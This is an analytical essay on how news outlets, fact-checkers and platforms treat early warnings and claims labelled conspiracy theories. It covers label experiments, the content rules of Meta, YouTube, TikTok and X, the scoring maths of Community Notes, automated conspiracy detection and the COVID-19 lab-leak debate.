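A ministry's denial that a dam is faulty is much stronger evidence when the ministry publishes its instrument readings too. Outside engineers could use the readings to expose a lie, so the ministry is less likely to issue such a denial if the dam is faulty. A reporter can ask for the readings, and a refusal is worth mentioning in the story, although it doesn't prove that there is a fault.

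Officials' claims of danger can also mislead, as they did in much of the press coverage before the Iraq war. And reporters can treat scientists' early statements as final. Some did this with the origin of COVID-19, and their newspapers later had to correct the stories.

### What fact-checkers can rate

Fact-checkers have more time than daily reporters, but their methods are poorly suited to forecasts, which seldom rest on a verifiable fact. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Under its published principles, its journalists look for statements that rest on a verifiable fact, don't check opinions, and judge each statement by the information available when the speaker made it.

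In the dam story, a fact-checker could rate the statement that a crack has grown by four millimetres since March, or that an inspection report gives a 2% chance of failure. But no rating on the scale obviously fits the statement that the chance really is 2%. As with the asteroid warnings, the engineer may have been right even if the dam is still standing a year later. "False" would be unfair, "True" would be premature, and "Half True" would suggest that the engineer was partly wrong.

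Fact-checkers sometimes rate claims about the future. In 2008 PolitiFact rated as "True" Barack Obama's claim that people who liked their health insurance could keep it under his plan, because it accurately described his proposal. In 2013, after insurers had sent millions of cancellation letters, PolitiFact named the promise its Lie of the Year. Someone who saw only the word "True" in 2008 could easily have taken it as a prediction.

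Fact-checks of exaggerated warnings can lead readers to underestimate a real risk. If an engineer estimates a 2% chance that a dam will burst and an activist turns this into "the dam is going to burst", a fact-checker can fairly object that the evidence doesn't support the activist's claim. But readers who see only the verdict "False" may conclude that the dam is safe. The phrase "no evidence" can also mislead, because it can mean either that inspectors searched for cracks and found none or that nobody has looked. In such cases, fact-checkers would do better to leave out the rating and explain which parts of the warning they could confirm.

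### Does the label lower belief?

Politicians sometimes call an accusation a conspiracy theory to deflect it, as David Cameron did as British prime minister and Chris Christie did as governor of New Jersey. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood tested whether the label makes people believe a claim less.

In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were, from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, and others described real events, such as the US government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. Sixty-seven participants saw all the claims labeled "conspiracy theories", and the other 83 saw them labeled "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 under both labels. The claims about real events averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

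Participants might already have made up their minds about these claims, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He had 802 Americans read a news article about accusations that Canada's ruling party had misused public money to win an election. Half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge in Wake of Canadian Election Result", and the other half saw the same headline with "Corruption Allegations" instead. On a scale from 1 to 7, the accusations averaged 4.81 with the "Conspiracy Theories" headline and 4.89 with the other. The label might have lowered belief slightly, but the data make a drop of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely.

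Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and more questions, including whether other people would ridicule the claim. Only one of 14 comparisons between the labels was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. That difference disappeared when they left out the 43 participants who misremembered which label they had seen, 42 of whom had read about "ideas" but remembered "conspiracy theories". Many readers apparently supply the label themselves, so avoiding it in a headline may not change much.

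Their other three studies tested whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 students at a British university, those who believed a claim less were slightly more likely to call it a conspiracy theory (correlations of −0.17 and −0.22 on two sets of claims). The other two studies compared more and less plausible versions of similar claims. In one pair, the Malaysian government was alleged to be hiding either that North Korea had hijacked the missing flight MH370 or that a black hole had swallowed it. Participants were more willing to apply the label to the less plausible versions, whether the same people rated both versions (150 participants) or different people rated each (151).

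These results fit Napolitano and Reuter's finding that people judge a story first and pick the label afterwards. But some of the less plausible claims also alleged worse behaviour, and participants may have been responding partly to that. For example, a drug company that deliberately spreads diseases is more wicked than one that does risky research.

*The Determinants of Conspiracy Theory Labeling* (Louis-Sidois, 2026) describes a planned experiment with French adults meant to separate these explanations. Participants will read a claim, such as that foreign powers secretly influence French elections, attributed to a left-wing politician, a right-wing politician or nobody. They will then say how plausible and how harmful the alleged plot is, and whether they would call the claim a conspiracy theory. If they apply the label more readily to claims from politicians they dislike, even when they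 find the claims equally plausible, partisanship must be part of the explanation. The study is due to run until July 2027, according to its registry entry, *Labeling (Mis)information* (2026).

People also tend not to notice when the label "conspiracy theory" fits their own beliefs. In *Call it a conspiracy*, Prims (2024) asked 254 people to read summaries of 20 news articles and identify the ten that contained a conspiracy theory. They classified about 13 of the 20 correctly on average, compared with 10 expected from guessing, and those who believed more of the conspiracy articles did considerably worse. In a second study, giving people a definition and asking them to apply it helped them recognise the conspiracy theories they believed, but they still believed them.

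The label could still do harm. Wood and Douglas and colleagues tested a mild use of it on anonymous readers, and neither tested a headline that dismissed a claim as "just another conspiracy theory". The label could also discourage people from speaking publicly. Douglas and colleagues cite French experiments in which people who had to defend a conspiracy theory were more afraid of social exclusion than people who had to criticise it. A second engineer who fears looking like a crank might not call the newspaper, which would then miss evidence even if the label changed no reader's mind.

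In the dam story, the label "conspiracy theory" could at most describe the accusation that the ministry is hiding the risk, since a dam can crack without anyone conspiring. With the headline "Engineer puts risk of dam failure at 2%; ministry disputes figure", readers can see who is making the claim, how large the alleged risk is and who disagrees. The newspaper can leave out the accusation of a cover-up until it has evidence that the ministry received the report and suppressed it.

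## How platforms remove, demote and annotate claims

If the newspaper turns down the dam engineer's story, the engineer can post it online and accuse the ministry of hiding the risk. Software will probably scan the post first, and a moderator who knows nothing about dams may later compare it with a written rule, but nobody at the platform will consult a second engineer.

The rules for removing and demoting posts rely on things a moderator can look up, mainly whether a claim contradicts a recognised authority and how much harm it could do. Community Notes, in which users write notes on other people's posts, relies on agreement between users who usually disagree.

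### What the rules prohibit

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it can't list every falsehood it wants to prohibit, partly because the facts keep changing. Under Meta's *Misinformation* policy, moderators remove a false claim only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes such as elections. An "authoritative third party" has to determine that the claim is false. For vaccines and health emergencies, public health authorities decide whether a claim is false and whether it is dangerous.

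Meta also removes some "unverifiable rumours" without requiring proof that they are false. A claim can qualify if its source is nearly impossible to trace, if it is too vague to debunk, or if it is "too irrational to be believed". The last criterion could have covered the warnings of the astronomers who met the giggle factor. That risk to legitimate warnings is limited because expert partners must also judge the rumour likely to contribute to imminent violence or injury.

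YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* prohibits content that contradicts the guidance of local health authorities and poses a serious risk of "egregious harm". Its examples include claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that tobacco does not cause cancer and that vaccines are part of a plan to reduce the population. In December 2024, the policy still named the World Health Organization as a second authority, but the current version doesn't. Outside medicine, YouTube's *Misinformation policies* cover only certain types of content, such as manipulated footage and interference with elections.

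TikTok's rules are broader. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general, reproduces the guidelines that took effect in September 2025. They prohibit misinformation that could cause "significant harm", which includes serious injury and the undermining of basic social institutions. They also ban climate change denial and conspiracy theories that call for violence or are linked to past violence. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) records that TikTok replaced these guidelines on 24 September 2026. The new version still allows TikTok to remove content or exclude it from the main feed, according to ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*.

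X, formerly Twitter, has mostly stopped removing posts for being false. It has withdrawn its policy on misinformation during crises, along with the help page that defined the term, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report* from early 2024. It kept a rule against deceptively edited images and video and later moved it, with the same wording, into a general policy on authenticity, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024.

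| Platform | What it removes | Who judges the claim | What happens in milder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Falsehoods likely to cause imminent physical harm or disrupt elections | Health authorities and other outside experts | Fact-checks abroad, Community Notes in the US |
| YouTube | Medical claims that could do egregious harm | Local health authorities | Fewer recommendations |
| TikTok (2025 rules) | Misinformation that could do significant harm | Moderators, advised by fact-checkers and experts | Exclusion from the main feed |
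| X | Seriously harmful manipulated media | Users, when they rate notes | Community Notes |

The engineer's post would probably stay up on all four platforms. YouTube's medical rule doesn't cover dams, and Meta would need an expert partner to judge the post false or unverifiable and likely to get someone hurt before removing it. TikTok would be the most likely to restrict it, by keeping it out of the main feed.

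### Claims that are true too early

If a claim contradicts an authority that has examined and rejected it, as with the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, that is a good reason to doubt it. But judging claims this way also wrongly flags true ones that the authority hasn't accepted yet. YouTube warns that its policies may lag behind new guidance, which can add a second delay after the time the health authority takes to change its position.

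The 1976 swine flu vaccinations show how a platform's rules could prohibit a warning that health authorities later accept. YouTube now prohibits claims that vaccines cause chronic side effects "such as cancer or paralysis", except for rare side effects that health authorities recognise. After the 1976 vaccinations, some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. A doctor who publicly blamed the vaccine for the first cases, before officials acknowledged any link, could have broken this rule. YouTube makes exceptions for first-hand experiences and for discussions of a particular study, so the doctor could perhaps have described the patients, but a general warning that the vaccine was paralysing people would have been harder to defend.

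In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus could spread through the air. Twitter extended its rules in March 2020 to cover content that went directly against guidance from authoritative health sources, according to its *Updating our approach to misleading information*. A moderator who applied that rule literally would have acted against people who correctly said the virus was airborne.

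These rules apply only where an authority has taken a position. A biologist who warns about a danger that no agency has studied does not contradict any guidance, but a biologist who says an approved product is dangerous does, even if both have equally good evidence.

A test based on likely harm has a different weakness, because the harm a claim does usually depends on whether it is true. A post from the engineer telling everyone below the dam to leave saves lives if the dam is about to burst, but causes a needless and possibly dangerous panic if the dam is sound. A moderator therefore has to judge whether the claim is true before applying the harm test, which was supposed to help with claims that moderators can't judge.

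The argument for relying on authorities anyway is that moderators need some standard, and people who contradict health agencies are usually wrong. Neil Levy's case for deferring to experts supports this up to a point, but it depends on other people catching the experts' mistakes, which platforms make harder when they remove objections. Someone can reasonably follow official guidance and still want others to be able to read the arguments against it.

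### Demotion

Demotion lets a platform limit the spread of a claim without removing it. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which it describes as coming close to breaking its rules. Its examples were miracle cures, the flat Earth and blatantly false claims about 11 September. People could still find the videos by searching. YouTube used human evaluators' ratings to train the software that identified them.

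Most TikTok viewers find videos through the For You feed, so a video kept out of it loses much of its potential audience. TikTok's 2025 rules exclude unverified claims about a crisis and posts that fact-checkers are still reviewing from the feed. They also exclude conspiracy theories that blame "powerful groups or institutions" and are likely to undermine public confidence or distort a matter of public importance.

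TikTok defines conspiracy theories as beliefs about unexplained events, or claims that reject generally accepted explanations. This definition is close to David Coady's and covers true theories as well as false ones. An older version of the rule, in TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity*, applied to "unfounded" general conspiracy theories, but the 2025 version omits that word. Read literally, the 2025 rule would have kept the Watergate accusations out of the feed in the summer of 1972, since they rejected the accepted explanation, blamed the president's staff and undermined public confidence. A lenient moderator could argue that the rule covers only false or misleading content, because it appears under the heading of misinformation, which TikTok defines that way. But in 1972 the moderator wouldn't have known whether the accusations were false.

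The dam post would run into this problem both as an unverified claim about a crisis and as an accusation against a ministry. For many subjects, holding back an unverified claim for a while is a sensible compromise, because the platform can restore the post later with little harm done. But a warning of imminent disaster may be useful only in the hours before anyone can verify it.

TikTok says that it lets people appeal when it removes their posts or makes them ineligible for recommendation. It took down a video that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had made to help people deal with misinformation, and rejected the charity's appeal. After Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, TikTok said that it had made a moderation error and restored the video in April 2026. An unknown engineer probably couldn't get a decision reversed by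 writing about it.

### How the rules changed

The largest removal campaign began with COVID-19. Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed about 27 million Facebook and Instagram posts for misinformation about the disease, according to TechPlugged's *Meta Lifts COVID-19 Misinformation Restrictions in Some Countries*. In May 2021 it stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made. In July 2022 the company asked its Oversight Board whether to keep removing COVID-19 misinformation or to label or demote it instead (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). Meta funds the Board, which operates semi-independently and advises the company on moderation.

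In April 2023, the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* advised Meta to keep removing false claims likely to cause imminent and significant physical harm for as long as the WHO considered COVID-19 an international emergency. The Board gave this advice because Meta insisted on a single global policy. It also wanted a review of the 80 specific claims on Meta's removal list to see which could still do harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board*. The WHO ended the emergency in May. In June, Meta dropped the rules in the United States and other countries that no longer treated the pandemic as a national emergency, as Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reported.

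Meta had removed the claims on its list for being dangerous as well as false, so a false claim could become permissible when the danger passed. The claims were no truer in June than in April, but people whose posts reappeared or stayed up after the change could easily have taken it as an admission that they had been right.

Twitter had already given up its COVID-19 rules, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. X's *COVID-19 Misinformation* (2022) page says that enforcement ended on 23 November 2022. YouTube retired its rules in stages. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that YouTube would offer a chance to rejoin to creators it had banned for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 or election rules that no longer applied. The offer depended on which rule a creator had broken, regardless of whether their claims had turned out to be right.

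In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with a version of Community Notes. The company then asked the Oversight Board where else it should introduce notes. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, found that notes could improve debate if they were fast, widely used and hard to manipulate. It warned against introducing them under repressive governments, during conflicts and in some elections. The design might be unsuitable as a platform's main defence against misinformation even in good conditions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board flags human rights risks in Meta's global Community Notes rollout*.

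Meta kept its rules on removal after this change. It said in its June 2026 *Community Notes PAO* that it still removed misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. For less dangerous claims, a viral post can now get a professional fact-check in many other countries, but in the United States it can get only a community note.

### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X instead uses a model that tries to separate how useful a note is from how well it suits the people rating it. The model predicts each rating as:

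rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here u stands for the rater (the user) and n for the note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives most of the terms plain names:

- μ is the general mood, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's friendliness, which is high for someone who likes almost every note.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for everything else. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.
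- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes how the software infers positions from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, by finding the division that best explains who likes which notes. The software chooses values for all the terms at once to make the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n (0.15) as on the viewpoint terms (0.03). The model therefore tends to attribute a note's popularity to viewpoint when either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain it.

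Suppose two notes each have 20 ratings, 16 "helpful" and 4 "not helpful". For simplicity, let μ be 0.2, i_u be 0 for everyone, and f_u be 1 for raters in camp A and −1 for those in camp B.

| | Partisan note | Cross-partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 16 of 16 | 8 of 10 |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 0 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall share "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
| f_n before penalties | 0.5 | 0 |
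| i_n before penalties | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| i_n after penalties | about 0.20 | about 0.41 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains most of the note's popularity, so its helpfulness score is low, and a thousand more favorable ratings from camp A wouldn't raise it above 0.40. Viewpoint explains none of the cross-partisan note's popularity, so the model predicts 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for everyone, the average rating in both camps.

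The penalties pull both scores towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalties have the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. With k ratings, the cross-partisan note scores 0.6 × k/(k + 8.97), which is 0.32 with 10 ratings and 0.41 with 20, so it needs at least 18 ratings of the same quality before X will show it.

*Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the model under the system's original name, set the threshold for showing a note at 0.40. Notes scoring −0.08 or below were labelled "not helpful", and those in between needed more ratings. The 0.40 threshold still applied in November 2026, according to Laprevotte. A note must now also have a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass several smaller checks. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has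 evaluated them. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status two weeks after it is written.

None of the terms measures truth. The model also has only one scale of viewpoints, which X chose "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). That scale can capture the main political division among raters but can easily miss a division between people who understand a subject and people who don't. If 95 raters from both camps liked a note saying that the dam was perfectly safe, and five dam engineers rejected it, the note would score about 0.69 on the assumptions above, and X would show it. Conversely, X would hide a correct note about the cracks if one camp trusted the ministry and the other distrusted it, because the ratings would resemble those of the partisan note in the table.

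### How well the notes work

The notes that people see tend to be accurate, at least on subjects where the evidence is good. Allen and colleagues, in JAMA in 2024, examined a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About 93% cited sources of high or moderate credibility, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024).

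According to Precision Vaccinations' *X Accurately Corrects Vaccine Misinformation by 97%*, 37% of the notes in the study dealt with conspiracy theories. This makes the study unusually relevant, but by 2023 scientists had studied the vaccines in enormous numbers of people, so both note writers and reviewers could look up the answers. The result is much weaker evidence of how raters would treat a note on a new danger, when the best available source might be one engineer's calculation. The study also covers only posts that somebody had written a note about.

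Notes are much weaker on speed and reach. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Earlier research he cites found that notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%, but typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note halves the last fifth of a post's sharing, it prevents roughly a tenth of the total.

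X never shows a note on 91% of posts that have at least one proposed note, according to another study that Laprevotte cites. This isn't necessarily a failure, because many proposed notes are bad or unnecessary. But some notes that raters like also stay hidden because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had passed every check in the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them had ratings good enough to pass eventually if they received more like them. Among those old enough to judge, 69% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first three days.

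He proposes to show a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already shown. The measures include how much support and opposition the note has in each camp. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule reproduced about three quarters of X's decisions to publish and added 35,945 notes. Where both systems published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Raters chosen to represent X's contributors as a whole found the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's system published. So X could probably show more notes without making them less helpful, though the test didn't check whether the added notes were true.

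Speed matters most during emergencies. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos studied the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024 and found that crowd-sourced notes had failed to counter the false information behind the crisis. Users hardly saw the notes during the riots. A delay could be just as damaging if the false post was a reassurance, such as a claim that a dam had no cracks, because the correction would be of little use if it appeared after people needed to leave.

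Organised groups can also exploit the rating system. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Lowering the threshold for showing notes would make some helpful notes harder to suppress, but would also make it easier to get bad notes shown.

Almost all this evidence comes from X. According to Laprevotte, Meta has reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes. More than 250,000 people had reportedly joined Meta's programme by 2025, and TikTok said that 80,000 users had qualified for its equivalent, Footnotes. These two participation figures come from a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which also criticises both companies for not releasing contributor data as X does. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the JAMA study's sampling or Laprevotte's calculations for either platform.

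### Can software tell a critic from a conspiracy theorist?

Platforms use software to find posts that may break their rules. For conspiracy theories, the hard part is to avoid flagging ordinary critics. "The ministry approved this vaccine too quickly" and "the ministry approved this vaccine to make us ill" share most of their words, but only the second alleges a plot.

PAN, a series of competitions in which research teams test software on the same texts, set this problem in 2024. Its English data consisted of 5,000 Telegram messages that opposed mainstream views on COVID-19, some suggesting a conspiracy and the rest criticising those views without suggesting one. According to *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026), teams trained their software on 1,379 conspiratorial and 2,621 critical messages, and the organisers tested it on another 345 conspiratorial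 and 655 critical ones.

The best English entry scored about 0.84 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A standard language model that the organisers supplied for comparison scored only slightly lower, at about 0.80. A program would score about 0.84 if, for example, it missed 35 of the 345 conspiratorial messages and wrongly flagged 38 of the 655 critical ones.

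About 89% of the messages that such a program flagged would be conspiratorial. As with the newsroom's filter, that share would fall on a platform where conspiratorial messages were rarer. If only 1,000 of 100,000 posts about a vaccine suggested a plot, the same error rates would produce about 900 correct flags and more than 5,700 wrong ones, so only about 14% of the flagged posts would be conspiratorial.

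Errors are most likely when the literal wording of a message differs from what its writer means. Someone can hint at a plot without naming the plotters ("funny how the trial data vanished"), or quote a conspiracy theory in order to mock it. The 2026 paper first trained a language model on the LOCO collection (23,937 conspiracy documents and 72,806 mainstream ones from 150 websites) to compensate for the small number of Telegram messages. The extra text should help the model with unfamiliar wording, but the model might also partly learn the style of conspiracy websites and then flag a critic who writes in that style.

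The PAN labels record whether a message suggests a conspiracy, which is roughly the neutral sense of the term, but leave out the most important question, whether the conspiracy is real. Even a program that got every label right would put an accurate post about the cigarette makers' cover-up in the same class as one about microchips in vaccines.

TikTok's report describes a more limited use of newer language models, which pick out the claims in a video for moderators to assess or send to fact-checkers. The company reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, so a person should still decide what to do with the engineer's video. That person can search a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined, but it is unlikely to cover a crack that nobody else has reported.

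## The COVID-19 laboratory-leak hypothesis

People who say that COVID-19 "came from a lab" can mean different things. The laboratory is usually the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where doctors identified the first cases. Some mean that a researcher might have caught a natural virus, from a bat in the field or a sample in the laboratory, and passed it on. Others mean that researchers might have altered a virus that later escaped by accident, or that somebody might have made the virus as a weapon.

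In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), an advisory group to the World Health Organization assessed the two kinds of accident separately. The group also summarised the views of US intelligence agencies, which differed from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Does it need a plot? | Could the genome reveal it? | US agencies in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural virus escaped | No | No | Divided |
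| An altered virus escaped | No | Possibly | Almost all rejected genetic engineering |
| Somebody made a weapon | Yes | Possibly | All rejected it |

If officials hid a laboratory accident, the concealment would be a conspiracy in the neutral sense, but the escape itself would still be an accident. Genetic evidence cannot settle the simplest claim, that a natural virus infected a laboratory worker, because the virus would look the same if it had first infected a market trader. Many scientists and journalists overlooked both points in early 2020.

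### The Lancet letter

On 18 February 2020, 27 public health scientists published a statement in The Lancet, a medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Taken literally, these words did not apply to the theory that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory. But the signatories did not mention that theory, and many readers thought they were condemning every theory that involved a laboratory.

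The letter's signatories also declared no competing interests. Emails later showed that Peter Daszak had drafted the letter and wanted to "avoid the appearance of a political statement", according to U.S. Right to Know's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force*. Daszak was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had used US government money for coronavirus research with scientists at the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that campaigns on the issue, but it quotes Daszak's own emails. Suryanarayanan's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2* reports that four other signatories also had roles at EcoHealth, two as board members, one as a vice-president and one as an adviser.

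The Lancet added a statement of Daszak's interests in 2021. By then, according to Times Higher Education, some leading scientists were taking the laboratory hypothesis seriously. The new statement described EcoHealth's Chinese partners only in general terms, as universities and government science organisations.

Readers needed to know about Daszak's interests to decide how much weight to give his opinion, although those interests don't show that the letter was wrong, and he knew more about the institute than most of its critics did. Unlike the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, who were arguing against their own research, Daszak was defending a partner. In a reply published in The Lancet, Ebright, Graner and colleagues wrote that the letter had a "silencing effect" on the wider debate. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that scientists decided not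 to write.

### From "not engineered" to "not from a laboratory"

Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues (2020) set out the scientific case in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, published in Nature Medicine on 17 March 2020. They looked for signs of design in the virus's genome, focusing on the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to a protein called ACE2 on human cells. The spike attached well, but in a way that had scored as less than ideal in computer models, so a designer would probably have chosen something else. A designer would probably also have built on one of the virus "backbones" that laboratories already used, but the genome matched none of them. Some pangolin coronaviruses had the same six key amino acids in the part of the spike that grips ACE2, so these could evidently arise naturally.

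The spike's furin cleavage site, where human enzymes can cut the spike, was harder to explain because none of the virus's closest known relatives had one. Andersen and colleagues answered that similar sites had evolved in other coronaviruses and that scientists had sampled only a tiny fraction of the coronaviruses in wild animals.

They also argued that passage, in which researchers grow a virus repeatedly in cells or animals and let it adapt, would have required a very similar starting virus, and nobody had described one. This argument is weaker, because laboratories don't publish every sample they hold. *The genetic structure of SARS‐CoV‐2 does not rule out a laboratory origin*, a journal article from November 2020, also disputed the argument about design. By then, researchers had more models for predicting how a spike would bind, and they had been combining parts of different coronaviruses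 for years.

None of the arguments in the Nature Medicine paper, even if sound, applied to the possibility that a researcher had caught an unaltered virus from a bat. Andersen and colleagues acknowledged that the original SARS virus had escaped from laboratories. They wrote that it was "currently impossible to prove or disprove" the other theories of SARS-CoV-2's origin. But in the next sentence they wrote "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", which went well beyond their evidence.

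In publicity for the paper, Andersen went further, saying "we can firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2 originated through natural processes" (Lab Manager, *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*). Within a month, the journal's page had received 3.77 million visits. When a reporter at the White House asked on 17 April whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease official, cited the paper.

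### The private messages

In 2023, a Republican-led House subcommittee obtained the scientists' emails and messages from the weeks when they were writing the paper. In messages published by U.S. Right to Know (2023), Andersen wrote on 1 February 2020 that the part of the spike that binds to cells was "definitely heavily mutated". He wasn't sure that this was unexpected and wanted to compare it with bat viruses first. But Grim reports in *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* that one of the scientists called a laboratory leak "highly likely" even after drafting the paper.

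The two parties gave opposite accounts of the messages at a hearing that July, recorded in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up* (2023). Brad Wenstrup, the Republican chairman, said the scientists had abruptly changed their views after a conference call with Fauci and Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He also objected that Andersen had described the group's main work as trying to disprove any laboratory theory. Raul Ruiz, the senior Democrat, replied that another scientist, Jeremy Farrar, had convened the call, that Fauci and Collins had hardly spoken on it, and that witnesses said neither man had helped draft the paper.

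Andersen was also waiting for Fauci's decision on a proposal for an $8.9 million NIH grant while he was writing the paper, according to The Intercept's *Key Scientist in Covid Origin Controversy Misled Congress* (2023). Like Daszak's partnership, this is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that Andersen wrote anything he didn't believe.

Trying to disprove a hypothesis and changing one's mind over several weeks are both ordinary science. Public, a news site that had accused Andersen of deception, quotes him as saying that the messages showed "scientists doing science and having private conversations". That is a fair defence of the doubts, but not of leaving them out of the paper. If one of the scientists had recently thought a leak highly likely, the scientists should have told readers what changed his mind or how much doubt remained. Robert Garry, another of the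 five, told the hearing that they had "specifically" not ruled out a laboratory origin, which fits one sentence of their conclusion but is hard to reconcile with the next.

The messages reveal nothing about what happened in Wuhan, because the people who wrote them had no access to the laboratory or the market.

### The label in the press

Journalists were already using the label "conspiracy theory" before the paper appeared. In February 2020, Senator Tom Cotton said in an interview that natural causes were "still the most likely hypothesis" but that "we at least have to ask the question" about the laboratory. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, reported these remarks in *Medical journal Lancet disavows coronavirus conspiracy theories*. Medical News Today presented Cotton as spreading rumours because he had accused the Chinese authorities of secrecy. The Washington Post said in a headline that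 month that he kept repeating a "conspiracy theory" that experts had "already debunked". The Post's story came out shortly before the Lancet letter, so the letter can't have caused that mistake.

But the letter made the claims easier to confuse. ChemDiv's *Scientists 'strongly condemn' rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak* mentioned two speculations, that scientists had engineered the virus and that a worker had caught it from a bat. It then quoted the letter's condemnation as though it answered both. NewsClick included a third, that China had been trying to make a bioweapon. Neither story gave readers any reason to think that the infected worker was more plausible than the engineered virus.

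By July 2020, two scientists who favoured a laboratory origin had complained in CounterPunch (2020) that many news sites had "simply labelled it a conspiracy theory". They mainly blamed the Nature Medicine paper. They had an interest in saying so, but the coverage of Cotton partly supports their complaint.

### Facebook's ban and the reversals of 2021

On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the "debunked" claims it would remove. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page that Facebook kept updating, Rosen (2020) writes that the company based the new list on consultation with the WHO and other health organisations. The list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism. Facebook could close pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list.

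The rule didn't literally prohibit saying that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but some journalists described it more broadly. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) called it a ban on posts "suggesting Covid-19 emerged from a laboratory". A user who read such a report could easily have decided not to post about a laboratory accident. Fact-checkers could still review posts that complied with the rule, and Facebook labelled and demoted those they rated false.

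Seven weeks after the ban, scientists from a joint WHO–China mission reported that a laboratory leak was the least likely of the explanations they had considered. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team's assessment of the laboratory had not been extensive enough and that the team had had trouble getting raw data, according to CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*.

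Opinion shifted quickly in May. Mid-month, 18 scientists wrote in a letter to the journal Science that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable, and that investigators should take both seriously. One of them, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, later produced some of the best evidence that the pandemic began at the market.

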